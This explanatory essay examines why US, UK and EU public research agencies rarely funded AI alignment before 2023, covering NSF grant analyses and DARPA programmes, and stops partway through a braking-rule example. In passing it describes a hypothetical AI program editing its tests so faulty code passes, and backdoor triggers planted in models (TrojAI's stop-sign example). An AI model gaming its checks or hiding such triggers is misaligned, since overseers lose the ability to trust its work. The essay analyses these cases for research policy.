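# Why government science funders rarely paid for AI alignment research before 2023

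## How public science funding works and how little reached alignment

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, especially systems at least as capable as people. It is part of AI safety, the wider field of preventing harm from AI systems, though public agencies and alignment researchers define the scope of that field differently. Before 2023, the main public research agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union spent heavily on AI but almost never invited proposals on alignment. Much of the funding for alignment research came from private donors, most of them close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good.

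Effective altruist donors had far less to spend than government science funders. They spent about $40 million on AI safety worldwide in 2019, according to Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023). The National Science Foundation (NSF) alone spent $465 million on AI in fiscal year 2019, according to *The National Science Foundation* (Harris, 2021), an overview for the US Congress. NSF could have matched the donors with about a twelfth of its AI budget. Neither NSF nor its counterparts did so, and explaining why starts with how such agencies choose what to pay for.

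### Four agencies

Congress created NSF in 1950 to support research and education outside medicine, and NSF's *Management’s Discussion and Analysis* describes it as the only federal agency that invests in basic research across all non-medical fields. It had $8.49 billion for fiscal year 2021. NSF runs no laboratories of its own. About 80% of its research and education money goes to universities and academic consortia, and about 13% goes to companies. Applicants largely choose the subjects, and the computer science directorate calls the research it supports "investigator-initiated". NSF receives more than 50,000 proposals each year. Outside experts rate them on intellectual merit and broader impacts, a programme officer makes a recommendation, and in many cases a division director makes the final decision. In fiscal year 2020, 28% of proposals succeeded. Harris also counts 177 "rotators" on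 the staff that year, who are scientists on loan for a few years, typically from universities. NSF is therefore likely to judge which problems matter much as the disciplines it funds do.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, works in nearly the opposite way to NSF. It had $3.50 billion in fiscal year 2021 and employs about 100 programme managers, who generally stay for three to five years and are expected to create new programmes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), these managers may consult peer reviewers but don't have to, although their office head and the agency's director must approve each project. NSF programme managers generally inherit existing programmes, must use review panels, and select projects mainly by the panels' rankings. Unlike NSF, DARPA funds mostly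 companies, which carried out 62% of its research and development in fiscal year 2020. Universities carried out 18% and other nonprofits 4%, so an independent alignment group could in principle have taken part.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the umbrella body for nine British funding councils. McAleese puts its total budget at around £8 billion a year, including about £1.5 billion for research grants. The most relevant council is the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which covers computer science and AI and has about £1 billion a year. Researchers at universities and other recognised UK research organisations can propose their own topics to it or apply to calls on themes the council has chosen.

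The European Union set up the European Research Council in 2007 to fund research that scientists propose themselves. The council's budget for 2021 to 2027 is about €16 billion. It sets no themes. Applicants can be of any nationality but need a host institution in the EU or an associated country. Panels of scientists judge proposals on scientific excellence alone. Most grants go to a single principal investigator, the researcher who leads the funded work and is responsible for it.

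### How a subject gets money

In an open competition, researchers choose their subjects and compete on merit. European Research Council grants work this way, as does much of what NSF and UKRI fund. An alignment proposal gets funded only if an eligible applicant submits it and a panel ranks it above most of its rivals, which may come from any part of the discipline. A field can therefore go without money without any official deciding against it, perhaps because nobody applied or because reviewers saw little merit in the question.

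A dedicated call, or "solicitation" in NSF's terms, is a published invitation for proposals on one subject, with its own budget. Outside reviewers would still rank the proposals in a call for alignment research, but those proposals would compete only with each other. NSF's AI Research Institutes programme is an example of what an agency can do once it has chosen its themes. It funded seven institutes in fiscal year 2020 at $20 million each over five years, and the next round covered eight areas, including human-AI interaction, biology and food systems. An agency issues a call only if someone inside it thinks the subject deserves one and expects enough good applicants to justify it. A call also alerts researchers who had never considered the subject that funding is available.

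The third arrangement is the manager-led programme, modelled on DARPA. A manager chooses the subject, sets milestones, picks the teams and can end a project that misses its targets. One convinced manager with two convinced superiors would have been enough to start an alignment programme. A hostile or uncomprehending review panel could therefore explain a lack of alignment grants at NSF, UKRI or the European Research Council, but could hardly explain the same lack at DARPA.

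### Reliability and alignment

All of these agencies paid attention to AI safety in some sense. Harris lists "safety, robustness, and explainability of AI systems" among NSF's AI investments in fiscal year 2020. Whether such work counts as alignment research depends on which of two kinds of system failure it addresses.

Suppose developers train a program to repair software by rewarding it whenever the repaired code passes its tests. If a user gives it a file full of unusual characters and it misreads a line and returns code that crashes, that is a failure of reliability, and more exactly of robustness, a system's ability to keep working on unusual or deliberately misleading inputs. It would be a failure of alignment if the program read the file correctly, worked out what the tests check, and edited the tests so that faulty code passed, because it would be competently pursuing the goal its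 training favoured, a passing test, when its users wanted software that works.

The two problems also need different remedies. Engineers can make crashes on odd files rarer with more varied training data and more testing, and a more capable program will usually handle more kinds of file. Greater capability does not by itself stop a program from editing tests, and it may make the edits harder to spot. Adding more tests of the same kind is also a poor remedy, because the program has learned to get past tests.

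Some research still bears on both problems. Interpretability research, which studies how a trained model arrives at its outputs, might reveal both the misread character and the program's search for a way around its tests. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a doctoral student's 2020 essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, gives transparency research, which is closely related, as the most obvious case of overlap. Transparency research was a core part of 6 of the 11 proposals for aligning advanced AI that the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had recently summarised. The essay also describes robustness as both a safety problem and a capabilities problem. A system that noise can reliably break is of limited use, so developers would have reason to fix it even if they had never heard of alignment. The essay's example of an institution in this middle ground is the Stanford Center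 for AI Safety, which worked on many of the relevant topics without mentioning alignment.

### The size of the gap

McAleese uses "AI safety" to mean research on reducing the risks from advanced AI, excluding fairness, privacy and disinformation. Total spending on AI safety in this sense was about $9 million in 2017. The figure comes from Seb Farquhar, who added up the budgets of organisations, including company teams, that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), his guest post for AI Impacts, puts spending at $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Spending then roughly doubled each year, to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. In that post Farquhar only forecast the 2017 total, at $10.5 million, and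 called it "a very loose guess". The $9 million probably comes from a later revision, since the 2020 essay on academic work quotes a total of $9.09 million from Farquhar under the date 2018.

McAleese reports about $40 million for 2019. The estimate comes from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, which used the grants database of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest private funder of AI safety research in this period. It covers only effective altruist spending, so the difference between $9 million and $40 million doesn't reliably measure growth. Toby Ord estimated $10 million to $50 million for 2020 in his book *The Precipice*.

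By comparison, McAleese's best guess is that academic sources outside the private safety funders provided about $1 million a year. University researchers did study alignment, but he is fairly sure that donors paid for most of the academic groups he lists. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy granted $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group at Berkeley. AI Impacts records that by early 2017 most of the funding for academic technical research on AI safety came through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit to which Elon Musk had given $10 million in 2015. McAleese calls his $1 million figure a conservative guess at what remains after he subtracts the donors' share. Nobody seems to have counted government grants using his definition of alignment research.

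His estimates of the same quantity range from $220,000 to $64 million. The lower figure includes only academics in the effective altruist community. The upper figure adds contributions from all other academics, so it depends on a judgement about how much research on related problems should count.

The 2020 essay, which McAleese cites for the generous view, shows where this judgement enters. It starts from a rough count of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and estimates the share of their work that is relevant to alignment:

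relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that aims at new capabilities, and S is the share that aims at present-day safety. CS is the part of capabilities research that also helps with present-day safety, and SL is the part of present-day safety research that also helps with alignment, the long-term problem. The essay treats each unit of this neighbouring work as 80% less effective than a unit of direct alignment research.

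SL multiplies both terms, so the result is proportional to it. If, to use invented numbers, C is 90%, CS is 5%, S is 10% and SL is 10%, the relevant share is 1.45%. That is about 1,200 of 84,000 researchers, or the equivalent of some 240 alignment researchers after the discount. This would have been a large contribution at a time when, by the essay's count, a round-up of the year's alignment literature covered about 110 researchers. If SL were 1%, the equivalent would be 24. No one has measured SL, and by the essay's own account, the relevance of all this work would be near zero if short-term and long-term safety are really separate problems.

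One reader of the essay replied that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to solve something else would not contribute much to its core problems. He credited the effective altruist side with around 70% of the total value produced, which would imply a discount much steeper than 80%. Another reader remarked that nobody would call animal welfare well funded just because universities employ many people who study animals. This is a good objection for research on the alignment problem itself, but a weaker one for interpretability, where the same technique can serve both alignment and other goals. The estimates are fairly good evidence that very little public money paid for research aimed at solving alignment. It remains unclear how much the far larger sums spent on neighbouring subjects also helped.

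All of these figures are historical, and private funding has since grown far beyond them. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the grant-making platform Manifund, lists 13 of the field's funders, whose entries add up to about $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion in expected giving for 2026. Both sums are rough because many entries are guesses and some money appears twice as it passes from one funder to another. The totals also include policy work and training, and the largest item for 2026, $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, is an allocation to catastrophic risks generally.

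| Year | Estimate | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Organisations working explicitly on risk from superintelligence | AI Impacts |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | As for 2014 | AI Impacts |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | As for 2014 | AI Impacts |
| 2017 | about $9 million | Total AI safety spending | McAleese |
| 2019 | about $40 million | Effective altruist spending only | McAleese |
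| 2023 | about $80 million | Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, with slight overlap | Sum of figures in McAleese |
| 2025 | about $566 million | 13 private funders, with overlap | Sum of entries in Manifund |
| 2026 | about $1.85 billion | The same funders, expected giving | Sum of entries in Manifund |

Companies also spent their own money. McAleese estimates from the size of their safety teams and typical salaries that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture together contributed $32 million a year. NSF's first call for proposals on safe learning-enabled systems alone raised his estimate of academic funding from about $1 million to $11 million for 2023.

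People have offered four explanations for the earlier shortfall. The first is that the agencies already funded safety under names such as "trustworthy AI", which they used for AI that is reliable, robust, explainable, fair and protective of privacy. A study of NSF's grant portfolio helps to test this claim. The second is that review procedures screened out alignment, because panels and grant timetables favoured established questions. The third is that safety researchers may rarely have applied, because private donors offered them money faster and with fewer conditions. The fourth is that academic grants were too small to pay for the necessary experiments, which required computing power and engineers on a scale that only companies could afford.

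## The National Science Foundation's grants for trustworthy AI

The US government described the alignment problem in an official research plan in 2016, seven years before NSF opened its first call on safe learning-enabled systems. NSF also paid for a good deal of research on making AI robust, explainable and fair. Together, these facts are the best argument that American agencies were funding safety all along under another name. The strength of that argument depends on how much of the research concerned the goals AI systems pursue.

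### The national plans

The 2016 *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* set out a framework for federal investment in AI research. It came from NITRD, the programme through which federal agencies coordinate their work on computing. Strategy 4 of the plan, "Ensure the Safety and Security of AI Systems", opens with four reasons why safety is difficult. Two apply to any complex machine, which may meet conditions nobody tested and whose operators may behave in ways that affect its safety. The other two are closer to alignment. "Emergent behavior" means that a system which keeps learning after its release may act in ways its designers find hard to predict. "Goal misspecification" means that a system's programmed goals may differ from the intended ones because people have trouble translating what they want into instructions, as when a program edits its tests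 so that faulty code passes.

Strategy 4 ends with a passage on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". It raises the possibility that AI systems will one day rewrite large parts of their own software, and it asks for research on four things:

- ways for a system to monitor whether it still behaves consistently with its designers' original goals
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
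- value learning, in which a system infers what its users want
- value frameworks that provably survive self-modification

The plan cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others, and a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence. Its drafters evidently knew the alignment literature. But the passage is only two sentences long, and an earlier chapter reports that most AI researchers thought general AI was decades away, so an official who read both would have had little reason to treat the problem as urgent.

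The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the largest society in the field, called the plan "a significant document" in comments to the government (AAAI 2018). NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* covers what agencies did to carry out the plan's strategies and describes the 2019 update as building on the 2016 version. The update repeated the passage on value alignment word for word. Most of the new material in Strategy 4 was about attackers, who might fool a system with doctored inputs, corrupt its training data or extract private information from it. But the update also added that methods for containing AI must keep pace with its capability, and its chapter on human-AI collaboration called value alignment an open research area.

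The 2019 update also listed programmes that agencies had begun since 2016 in support of Strategy 4. The Department of Transportation had issued guidance on automated vehicles. DARPA and IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, had announced three programmes to defend AI systems against attacks. The list included nothing on value learning, confinement or self-modification, and nothing from NSF. The list was selective, so an omission is only weak evidence, but officials would have had good reason to mention a value-alignment programme if they had one. NSF's Fairness in AI programme was listed under Strategy 3, which covers ethical, legal and social questions. NSF ran the programme jointly with Amazon, and its topics included bias, transparency, explainability and accountability.

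The government also highlighted fairness research when it described its progress on AI. According to Federal Times' *Can the federal government be sure its AI isn't biased* (2019), the White House science office featured an NSF-funded study of fairness criteria, the rules that developers impose on a system so that it treats groups of people equally. The researchers had shown that such criteria do not in general improve people's well-being over time and can do harm. This finding is somewhat related to alignment because it concerns a gap between a specified goal and the intended one. However, the study dealt with decisions about groups of people and offers little insight into a capable system pursuing a goal of its own.

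Later reporting makes alignment work no easier to find. A table in the National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024) marks eleven of 21 federal bodies, including NSF, for Strategy 4. A mark means "some level of effort", so an agency that tests self-driving cars gets the same mark as one that studies value learning.

When the White House asked for advice on another update to the plan, some respondents commented on its long-term part. GCRI (2022), a research institute on catastrophic risk, agreed that value alignment was an important open problem. *Recommendations to OSTP*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, made caution about long-term research towards general-purpose or human-like AI the first of its 15 recommendations. The government had acknowledged the problem and outside experts had reminded it, but it had no programme to address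 it.

### What the grants paid for

Even without a dedicated programme, researchers could win individual grants in NSF's open competitions. The best evidence on these is *Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of grants made by NSF's computer science directorate in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. The Federation is a policy research organisation that wanted NSF to spend more on trustworthy AI. NSF had published no breakdown, so the Federation built one from NSF's public award database.

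The analysts searched for AI terms such as "machine learning", "computer vision" and "reinforcement learning". They kept the search broad to miss few AI grants, and it returned about 1,000 awards a year, many of which had little to do with AI. They gave each award a random number and took the 100 lowest for each year, for a sample of 500 from about 5,000. Then they read every title and abstract and sorted the grants by hand. Four categories counted as trustworthy AI: interpretability, robustness and safety, fairness, and privacy. Grants could also go under capabilities (work on making AI more competent) or applications (the use of existing AI in other sciences). The analysts put awards that weren't about AI under "other" and left them out when calculating shares.

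The analysts estimated that between 10% and 15% of the directorate's AI money went each year to projects whose main aim was trustworthy AI. Robustness received the most, at about 6%, and interpretability and fairness received about 2% each. Including projects with trustworthy AI as a second or third aim brought the total to about 18%. The analysts saw no trend in the total over the five years, even though NSF's leaders had increasingly emphasized trustworthy AI in public.

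Privacy was the only category that grew, but the published figures for its growth are inconsistent. The summary gives an increase from 0.1% to about 5%, while the body of the analysis gives one from under 1% in 2018 to over 6% in 2022, which made privacy the largest of the four categories. Both versions show a steep increase, which began around fiscal year 2020. The analysts could not explain it.

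If the directorate's percentages held across NSF's whole AI budget of $465 million in fiscal year 2019, trustworthy AI received $47 million to $70 million that year, compared with roughly $40 million from effective altruist donors for AI safety. Robustness and interpretability, the two categories closest to alignment, would have received about $37 million together. If all of that counts as safety research, NSF alone funded about as much of it as those donors combined.

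Very little of NSF's AI funding came through calls dedicated to trustworthiness. The Federation put these programmes at around $20 million a year, out of nearly $800 million a year for AI research. That is about 2.5%, and the share before 2023 was even smaller. The programmes it names are Fairness in AI, the call on safe learning-enabled systems, which opened only in 2023, and the one of seven recently established AI Institutes that works entirely on trustworthy AI. By McAleese's figures, the safe-systems call provided about $10 million in 2023. An institute funded on 2020 terms would cost $4 million a year. Subtracting both leaves perhaps $6 million a year, much of it presumably for fairness. So before 2023, researchers working on robustness or interpretability mostly had to compete for grants with the rest of computer science.

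### How much a sample of 100 can show

The analysts warned that their figures were approximate and rested on individual judgement. The sample is also small. If all 100 awards in a year's sample were AI grants of equal size, a 2% share would be two grants. Since many of the 100 were not about AI, a 2% share could easily be a single grant.

| Category | Reported share of AI funds | Grants a year, if all 100 were AI grants of equal size |
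|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | about 6% | 6 |
| Interpretability | about 2% | 2 |
| Fairness | about 2% | 2 |
| Privacy, 2018 | 0.1% (summary) or under 1% (body) | 0 or 1 |
| Privacy, 2022 | about 5% (summary) or over 6% (body) | 5 or 6 |
| All four as main aim | 10–15% | 10–15 |
| Any partial focus | about 18% | 18 |

With numbers this low, chance can produce large swings. If exactly 2% of NSF's AI grants were for interpretability every year, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 13% of the time and four or more about 14% of the time. An analyst could find none one year and four the next even though NSF had changed nothing. Chance could also hide a real change. If NSF had doubled interpretability from 2% to 4% of its grants, the later sample would still show no increase about one time in four. A rise in the total from 10% to 15% would not show up about one time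 in six.

The percentages are shares of money, so they also depend on the size of each grant. One award of three times the usual amount could raise a category's share from 2% to about 4%. In a sample of at most 100 grants, the 0.1% share for privacy can only come from an award of a tenth of the average size or less.

The categories also don't quite add up over time. Robustness, interpretability and fairness together made up about 10% and reportedly showed no trend. If privacy grew by five or six points, the total should have risen from about 10% to 15% or more, but the analysts saw no trend in it. Noise in the other categories probably hid the rise. The data support little more than the analysts' more cautious claim that there were no "dramatic shifts".

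The five-year averages are more reliable. Ten grants out of 500 would put the true share of interpretability between 1% and nearly 4%, and the range would be somewhat wider once awards outside AI are removed. The study is therefore decent evidence that NSF gave a modest minority of its AI money to trustworthy AI and very little to interpretability. It is poor evidence on whether NSF responded to the national plans, because a moderate response would have been hard to detect.

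Sorting grants by their abstracts adds an error of unknown direction. The analysts acknowledged that they may have missed aims that appeared only in the full proposals. Applicants may also have put "robust" or "explainable" in an abstract because they expected NSF to like those words.

### Academic work next to alignment

Even a perfect count of robustness grants would not show how much they helped with alignment. Gavin Leech gave the most favourable answer in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. He argued that academics in neighbouring subjects contributed at least as much as the people working on alignment directly, to within an order of magnitude, even after he discounted the academics' contribution by 80%.

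Leech's argument assumes that at least some work on current systems will carry over to much more capable ones, which he called the weak form of the "mid-term safety hypothesis". Given that assumption, his conclusion follows from the size of academia. He tried to err on the low side by leaving out industry and every discipline except computer science, and by counting the best-known university alignment groups as part of the dedicated field. He also gave academia no credit for its supply of senior researchers, its students or its influence on policy. He described the resulting interval as "vast".

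As a check, Leech looked for academic work that had proved relevant to alignment and found several examples from the previous two decades. One was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what someone is trying to achieve from how they behave. This is a form of the value learning that the 2016 plan asked for. Another was adversarial training, in which developers train a system on inputs designed to make it fail. Leech's list shows that ordinary academic research could produce ideas useful for alignment. But he counted researchers and papers rather than grants, so the list doesn't show that NSF paid for any of this work.

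A commenter pointed out that Leech had listed nine academic contributions from twenty years, then named two from the dedicated field in 2019 alone that he considered more significant. This counts against the idea that academia and the dedicated field contributed similar amounts. Leech answered that the nine were only the ones he had come across. After reading the replies, he concluded that his numbers were wrong but his argument was sound.

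The more damaging reply is that many academics studied narrow systems. The Federation illustrates its categories with examples of projects. One finds out which features of a résumé make a ranking program score it highly. Another, for robustness, helps an image-recognition model learn useful patterns instead of accidental ones. Each of these programs takes one input and returns a score or a label, and it makes no plans and has no opportunity to get past its overseers. Research on such programs can reduce mistakes without addressing what a general system would do in pursuit of a goal. The analysts did not report how many grants dealt with narrow systems, but such work was a large part of machine learning in those years.

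One commenter on Leech's essay, who was putting AI models into hospital radiology clinics, also criticized explainability research. He believed that over 90% of it had very little value for understanding how models work, and wrote that most of it produces explanations after the fact to increase users' trust. The 90% figure is his impression, but he also cited published experiments in which popular methods failed to reveal a model's actual mechanism, and others in which they did little to help people predict what it would do.

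The commenter made an exception for OpenAI's "circuits" research, which traced computations through individual neurons and the connections between them. The researchers had developed those methods on image-recognition networks, which are also narrow systems. The objection to narrow classifiers therefore goes too far if it dismisses all research on them. A method that exposes a network's mechanism may also work on a more general model, but one that only produces a plausible explanation of a résumé score will not. The commenter was unsure how well the circuits methods would transfer.

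Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets a specification, has a different weakness. In a project typical of the field's aims, described on CPS-VO, a website for research on computer-controlled physical systems, researchers want tools to analyse an AI controller together with the machine it operates, such as a car or a drone, and check that the combination is safe and reliable. For a car, engineers can specify at least part of what "safe" means. Another of Leech's readers objected that nobody can yet write a specification for "is aligned" or "doesn't manipulate us", or even for recognising kittens. He argued that there is nothing to prove until alignment researchers supply one, but accepted that the methods might become useful after that.

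Leech's critics also disagreed with the funding advocates about which research lacked money. The radiology commenter thought companies already had strong commercial reasons to fix robustness. The Federation argued that industry might underinvest in many parts of trustworthy AI and that academics could usefully fill the gap. Both can be right, since a company has strong reason to make its own product reliable but much less reason to pay for general knowledge that its competitors can use.

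Another reader of the essay observed that neglect of a subject matters little if a well-funded one can take its place. Robustness cannot take the place of alignment, because reliability makes a system with the wrong goal no safer, and a well-aligned system is still dangerous if it fails on unusual inputs. If both are necessary, $37 million a year for robustness and interpretability does little to make up for a lack of alignment funding, except where the research serves both. As a rough estimate, if a tenth of that money bore on alignment, applying Leech's discount would give about $0.7 million a year of equivalent alignment research, close to McAleese's guess of $1 million for all academic sources. The tenth is an assumption, so the agreement shows only that McAleese's guess is compatible with a large budget for trustworthy AI.

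### Alignment grants before 2023

NSF may still have funded some alignment research directly. Value learning was an established topic in robotics and machine learning by 2018, so at least one proposal on it probably won an open competition. Nobody seems to have published a list of such grants, and the available studies could not have produced one.

The Federation had no category for alignment. Its analysts would have put a project on systems that seek the wrong goal under robustness and safety, which included work on identifying risks and failure modes. They might well have put inverse reinforcement learning under capabilities, because it also makes robots more competent. The sample was also too small. If ten of the 5,000 awards had been for alignment, a one-in-ten sample would have included one of them on average, and none about a third of the time.

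A complete count is possible, since NSF's award database is public and includes abstracts. "Alignment" alone would be a poor search term, because computer scientists also use it for matching sentences in translation and biologists use it for comparing genetic sequences. A useful search would need to combine "value alignment" with terms such as "reward", "human preferences" and "inverse reinforcement learning", and someone would then have to read the abstracts and judge whether each project was about a system's goals or only its performance. Until someone does this, the evidence supports claims about NSF's priorities better than the claim that it funded no alignment research. In recommendations written after the plan's 2023 revision, the Federation was still urging NSF to open more calls on specific problems in trustworthy AI and to concentrate on large, advanced models such as GPT-4.

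## Defence research programmes on assured and explainable AI

Review panels may help explain why alignment research received so little NSF funding, but DARPA's managers can start programmes without such panels. Before 2023 they started programmes on AI failures and spent tens of millions of dollars a year on them. None of the main programmes focused on capable systems that pursue the wrong goal.

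Programme managers had a good deal of freedom to choose what to fund. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the 2016 call for the best-known of these programmes, lists one technical contact, the programme's manager, David Gunning. Ten years later, in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, another manager, Benjamin Grosof (2026), cited several of his own papers among the foundations of a programme he was about to launch. The agency was also willing to take on odd subjects. Breaking Defense (2020) quoted DARPA's Peter Highnam on opportunities "outside the comfort zone of other places", such as a helicopter landing pad that a team could spray onto gravel.

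The main limit on DARPA's funding of alignment research was the agency's purpose. Its director at the time, Steven Walker, told Congress in *Statement by Dr. Steven Walker* (2018) that DARPA had a single mission, to invest in breakthrough technologies for national security. A manager who wanted to fund alignment research would have had to present it as a defence problem. Some may have tried, but the lack of an alignment programme shows that none succeeded.

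### Explainable AI

Most machine learning systems give users an answer without reasons. An analyst whose software flags a video clip can't tell whether the software has found something important or made a mistake. DARPA wanted systems that could explain to such users their decisions, their weaknesses and how they would behave in future. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) presented the plan to prospective applicants in August 2016. Work began in May 2017 and was due to last four years.

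*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes eleven teams that built systems and a twelfth that studied the psychology of explanation. Universities led seven of the eleven. Some teams modified neural networks to learn features that people can name. Others built models with a readable structure, or treated a finished system as a black box and fitted a simpler model to its behaviour. A team at Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts, so that its system could give two wheels and handlebars as its reasons for classifying an object as a bicycle. Charles River Analytics searched networks for user-defined concepts, added or removed each one, and built a causal model from the resulting changes.

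DARPA judged the explanations by their effect on users. The Naval Research Laboratory, which ran the evaluation, planned to compare users who received full, partial or no explanations, both with each other and with users of an ordinary system that could not produce them. The teams would measure whether users were satisfied, did their task better, could predict the system's behaviour in new situations, and knew when to distrust it.

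Gunning and Aha report that a Rutgers team explained a model's conclusions by showing people a few well-chosen examples. The examples helped people reason more accurately about how the model handled unfamiliar images and, on familiar images, judge how far to trust it. SRI International's first studies found that explanations substantially improved users' performance. These findings come from the programme's own manager, about a year into the work, and concern how explanations helped users with particular tasks.

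Some of this research was close to alignment. People who can predict what a system will do in new situations have some protection if it has the wrong goal. BBN and Charles River studied the insides of networks, in work that resembles OpenAI's "circuits" research. People interested in AI safety noticed the programme. *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*, a post on a mirror of the forum LessWrong, quotes the call's promise of a software library for building explainable systems.

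The evaluation was less suited to alignment. A user can like an explanation, and do better work with it, even if it omits a goal that did not affect the system's behaviour in the experiment. The risk is greatest where a simpler model supplies the explanation, as in a Texas A&M project that trained simple models to mimic deep networks. The simple model is reliable only for the kinds of input on which someone has compared it with the original. If the original behaves well on all of those and badly elsewhere, the explanation will not reveal the bad behaviour.

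### Assured Autonomy and defences against attack

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme dealt with learning-enabled systems, such as drones or driverless cars with some machine-learned components. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Program Aims to Increase Autonomous System Predictability, Safety* reported its launch under manager Sandeep Neema. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) explained that existing verification methods worked only for machines that don't learn and that operate in well-understood surroundings. The agency asked teams for mathematical proofs of safety properties, tests in simulation, algorithms that enforce safety constraints, and monitors that detect when conditions no longer resemble the training data.

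The same document gives both programmes' budgets in millions of dollars. It also covers Human-Machine Symbiosis, a programme on machines that work with people as partners.

| Programme | Fiscal year 2018 | Fiscal year 2019 | Requested for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | 17.45 | 18.83 | 26.05 |
| Assured Autonomy | 15.70 | 17.52 | 25.55 |
| Human-Machine Symbiosis | none | 8.60 | 16.88 |

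DARPA's Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy programmes together had $36.4 million in fiscal year 2019, close to the roughly $40 million that effective altruist donors spent on AI safety worldwide in 2019. A lack of money alone therefore can't explain why DARPA stayed out of alignment research.

Human-Machine Symbiosis came closest to alignment, at least in its wording. Its plans for 2019 included "human-aligned agent technologies" that would learn to support individual operators in planning tasks. Such an agent would almost certainly have to learn something about what its operator wants, which is a modest form of value learning. Plans for 2020 included systems that improve with feedback from a human operator. These are single lines in a programme mostly about making teams of people and machines perform better. They are weak evidence of an interest in alignment, but they show that the agency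 had some familiarity with the idea.

Keyword searches can also overstate DARPA's spending on AI safety. DARPA requested $24.1 million for 2020 for a programme called Accelerating Artificial Intelligence, which would in part assess "trustworthiness and intent". A search for such words would have included the programme, but its plans mention interviews and vetting, so it was apparently meant to assess the intent of people rather than AI systems.

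Other programmes aimed to protect AI from attackers. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) requested $9 million for "Adversarial AI for RF", a programme on radio and electronic warfare. It was meant to make military AI safer, more reliable and harder for enemies to trick into errors. A broader programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, sought defences that would work against many kinds of doctored input.

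Teams in IARPA's TrojAI programme tried to build tools that examine a finished model and detect whether someone has planted a hidden trigger in it. For example, an attacker might slip altered pictures into the training data of a model that reads road signs. The model would then read every sign correctly except stop signs with a certain yellow sticker, which it would take for speed limit signs. Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal this unless a tester happened to use the sticker.

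TrojAI is closer to alignment than most robustness research is, because alignment researchers also worry about a system that behaves well in tests and badly later. But TrojAI looks for triggers planted by an attacker. These are usually small additions to a model that otherwise does its job, and researchers can plant thousands of them to practise on. A wrong goal could arise from ordinary training without an attacker and might have no single trigger, and researchers would have no labelled examples to study. TrojAI's tools might help with such a goal, but success against planted triggers would be limited evidence that they do.

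### The military user

DARPA justified this work by the needs of soldiers and analysts. Its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* argues that future "warfighters" must be able to understand, trust and manage their machines. DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a summary from the Pentagon's operational test office, gives the same reason. Gunning told AFCEA, a defence communications association, that some military and medical users need to know exactly how a system approached a decision, even if many commercial users don't. Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, said in the Department of Defense's *DARPA Aims to Develop AI, Autonomy Applications Warfighters Can Trust* that trustworthy AI matters particularly for life-or-death recommendations.

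In this picture, a commander sets the task and the machine either performs it or fails. This suited what the military was buying. More than two-thirds of its science and technology money for AI also related to autonomy, according to CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, and much research on autonomy concerns unmanned vehicles. Engineers can write down most of what success means for a drone that has to fly a route and avoid obstacles, so they have much less need for research on how a machine comes to have the right goal.

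DARPA also wanted developers, users and senior leaders to trust AI enough to deploy it, and it expected Assured Autonomy to let the Defense Department deploy learning-enabled systems faster. Alignment research may instead produce reasons not to deploy a system at all. A programme manager could still have made the case for it to the Pentagon, since military leaders would not want a weapon that pursued its own goals, but that case would have been harder to make while the weapons in question could perform only narrow tasks.

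Doubts about advanced AI probably played a smaller part among defence funders than among civilian researchers. DARPA described "human-like intelligence" as critically important because some military operations would move too fast for unaided people. It used the term to mean machines that understand speech, answer questions and learn from experience, and it planned to build them.

An agency without compulsory review panels still focused on robustness, explanation and verification, much as NSF's grant winners did. Panels may have blocked alignment proposals at NSF, but removing them would not have been enough to produce an alignment programme.

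### A distance rule in practice

An example where DARPA's approach works shows its strength most clearly. A delivery vehicle drives straight towards a stationary obstacle, and a neural network estimates the distance from camera images. The numbers in this example are invented, but the method is the general one.

Engineers first write the property they want as a formula:

always (d ≥ 5 metres)

Here d is the true distance. "Always" is an operator from temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, so the formula covers every moment of the drive. The vehicle never has access to d itself, only to the network's estimate m. The engineers therefore need a rule about m that guarantees the property of d:

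brake fully if m ≤ 5 + vt + v²/2b + e

The vehicle travels at v = 10 metres per second. The delay t from one reading until the brakes respond to the next is at most 0.2 seconds, so the vehicle covers at most 2 metres in that time. The brakes slow it by b = 5 metres per second each second, so it needs another 10 metres to stop. The engineers assume that the network is never wrong by more than e = 2 metres. The vehicle therefore brakes when m falls to 5 + 2 + 10 + 2 = 19 metres.

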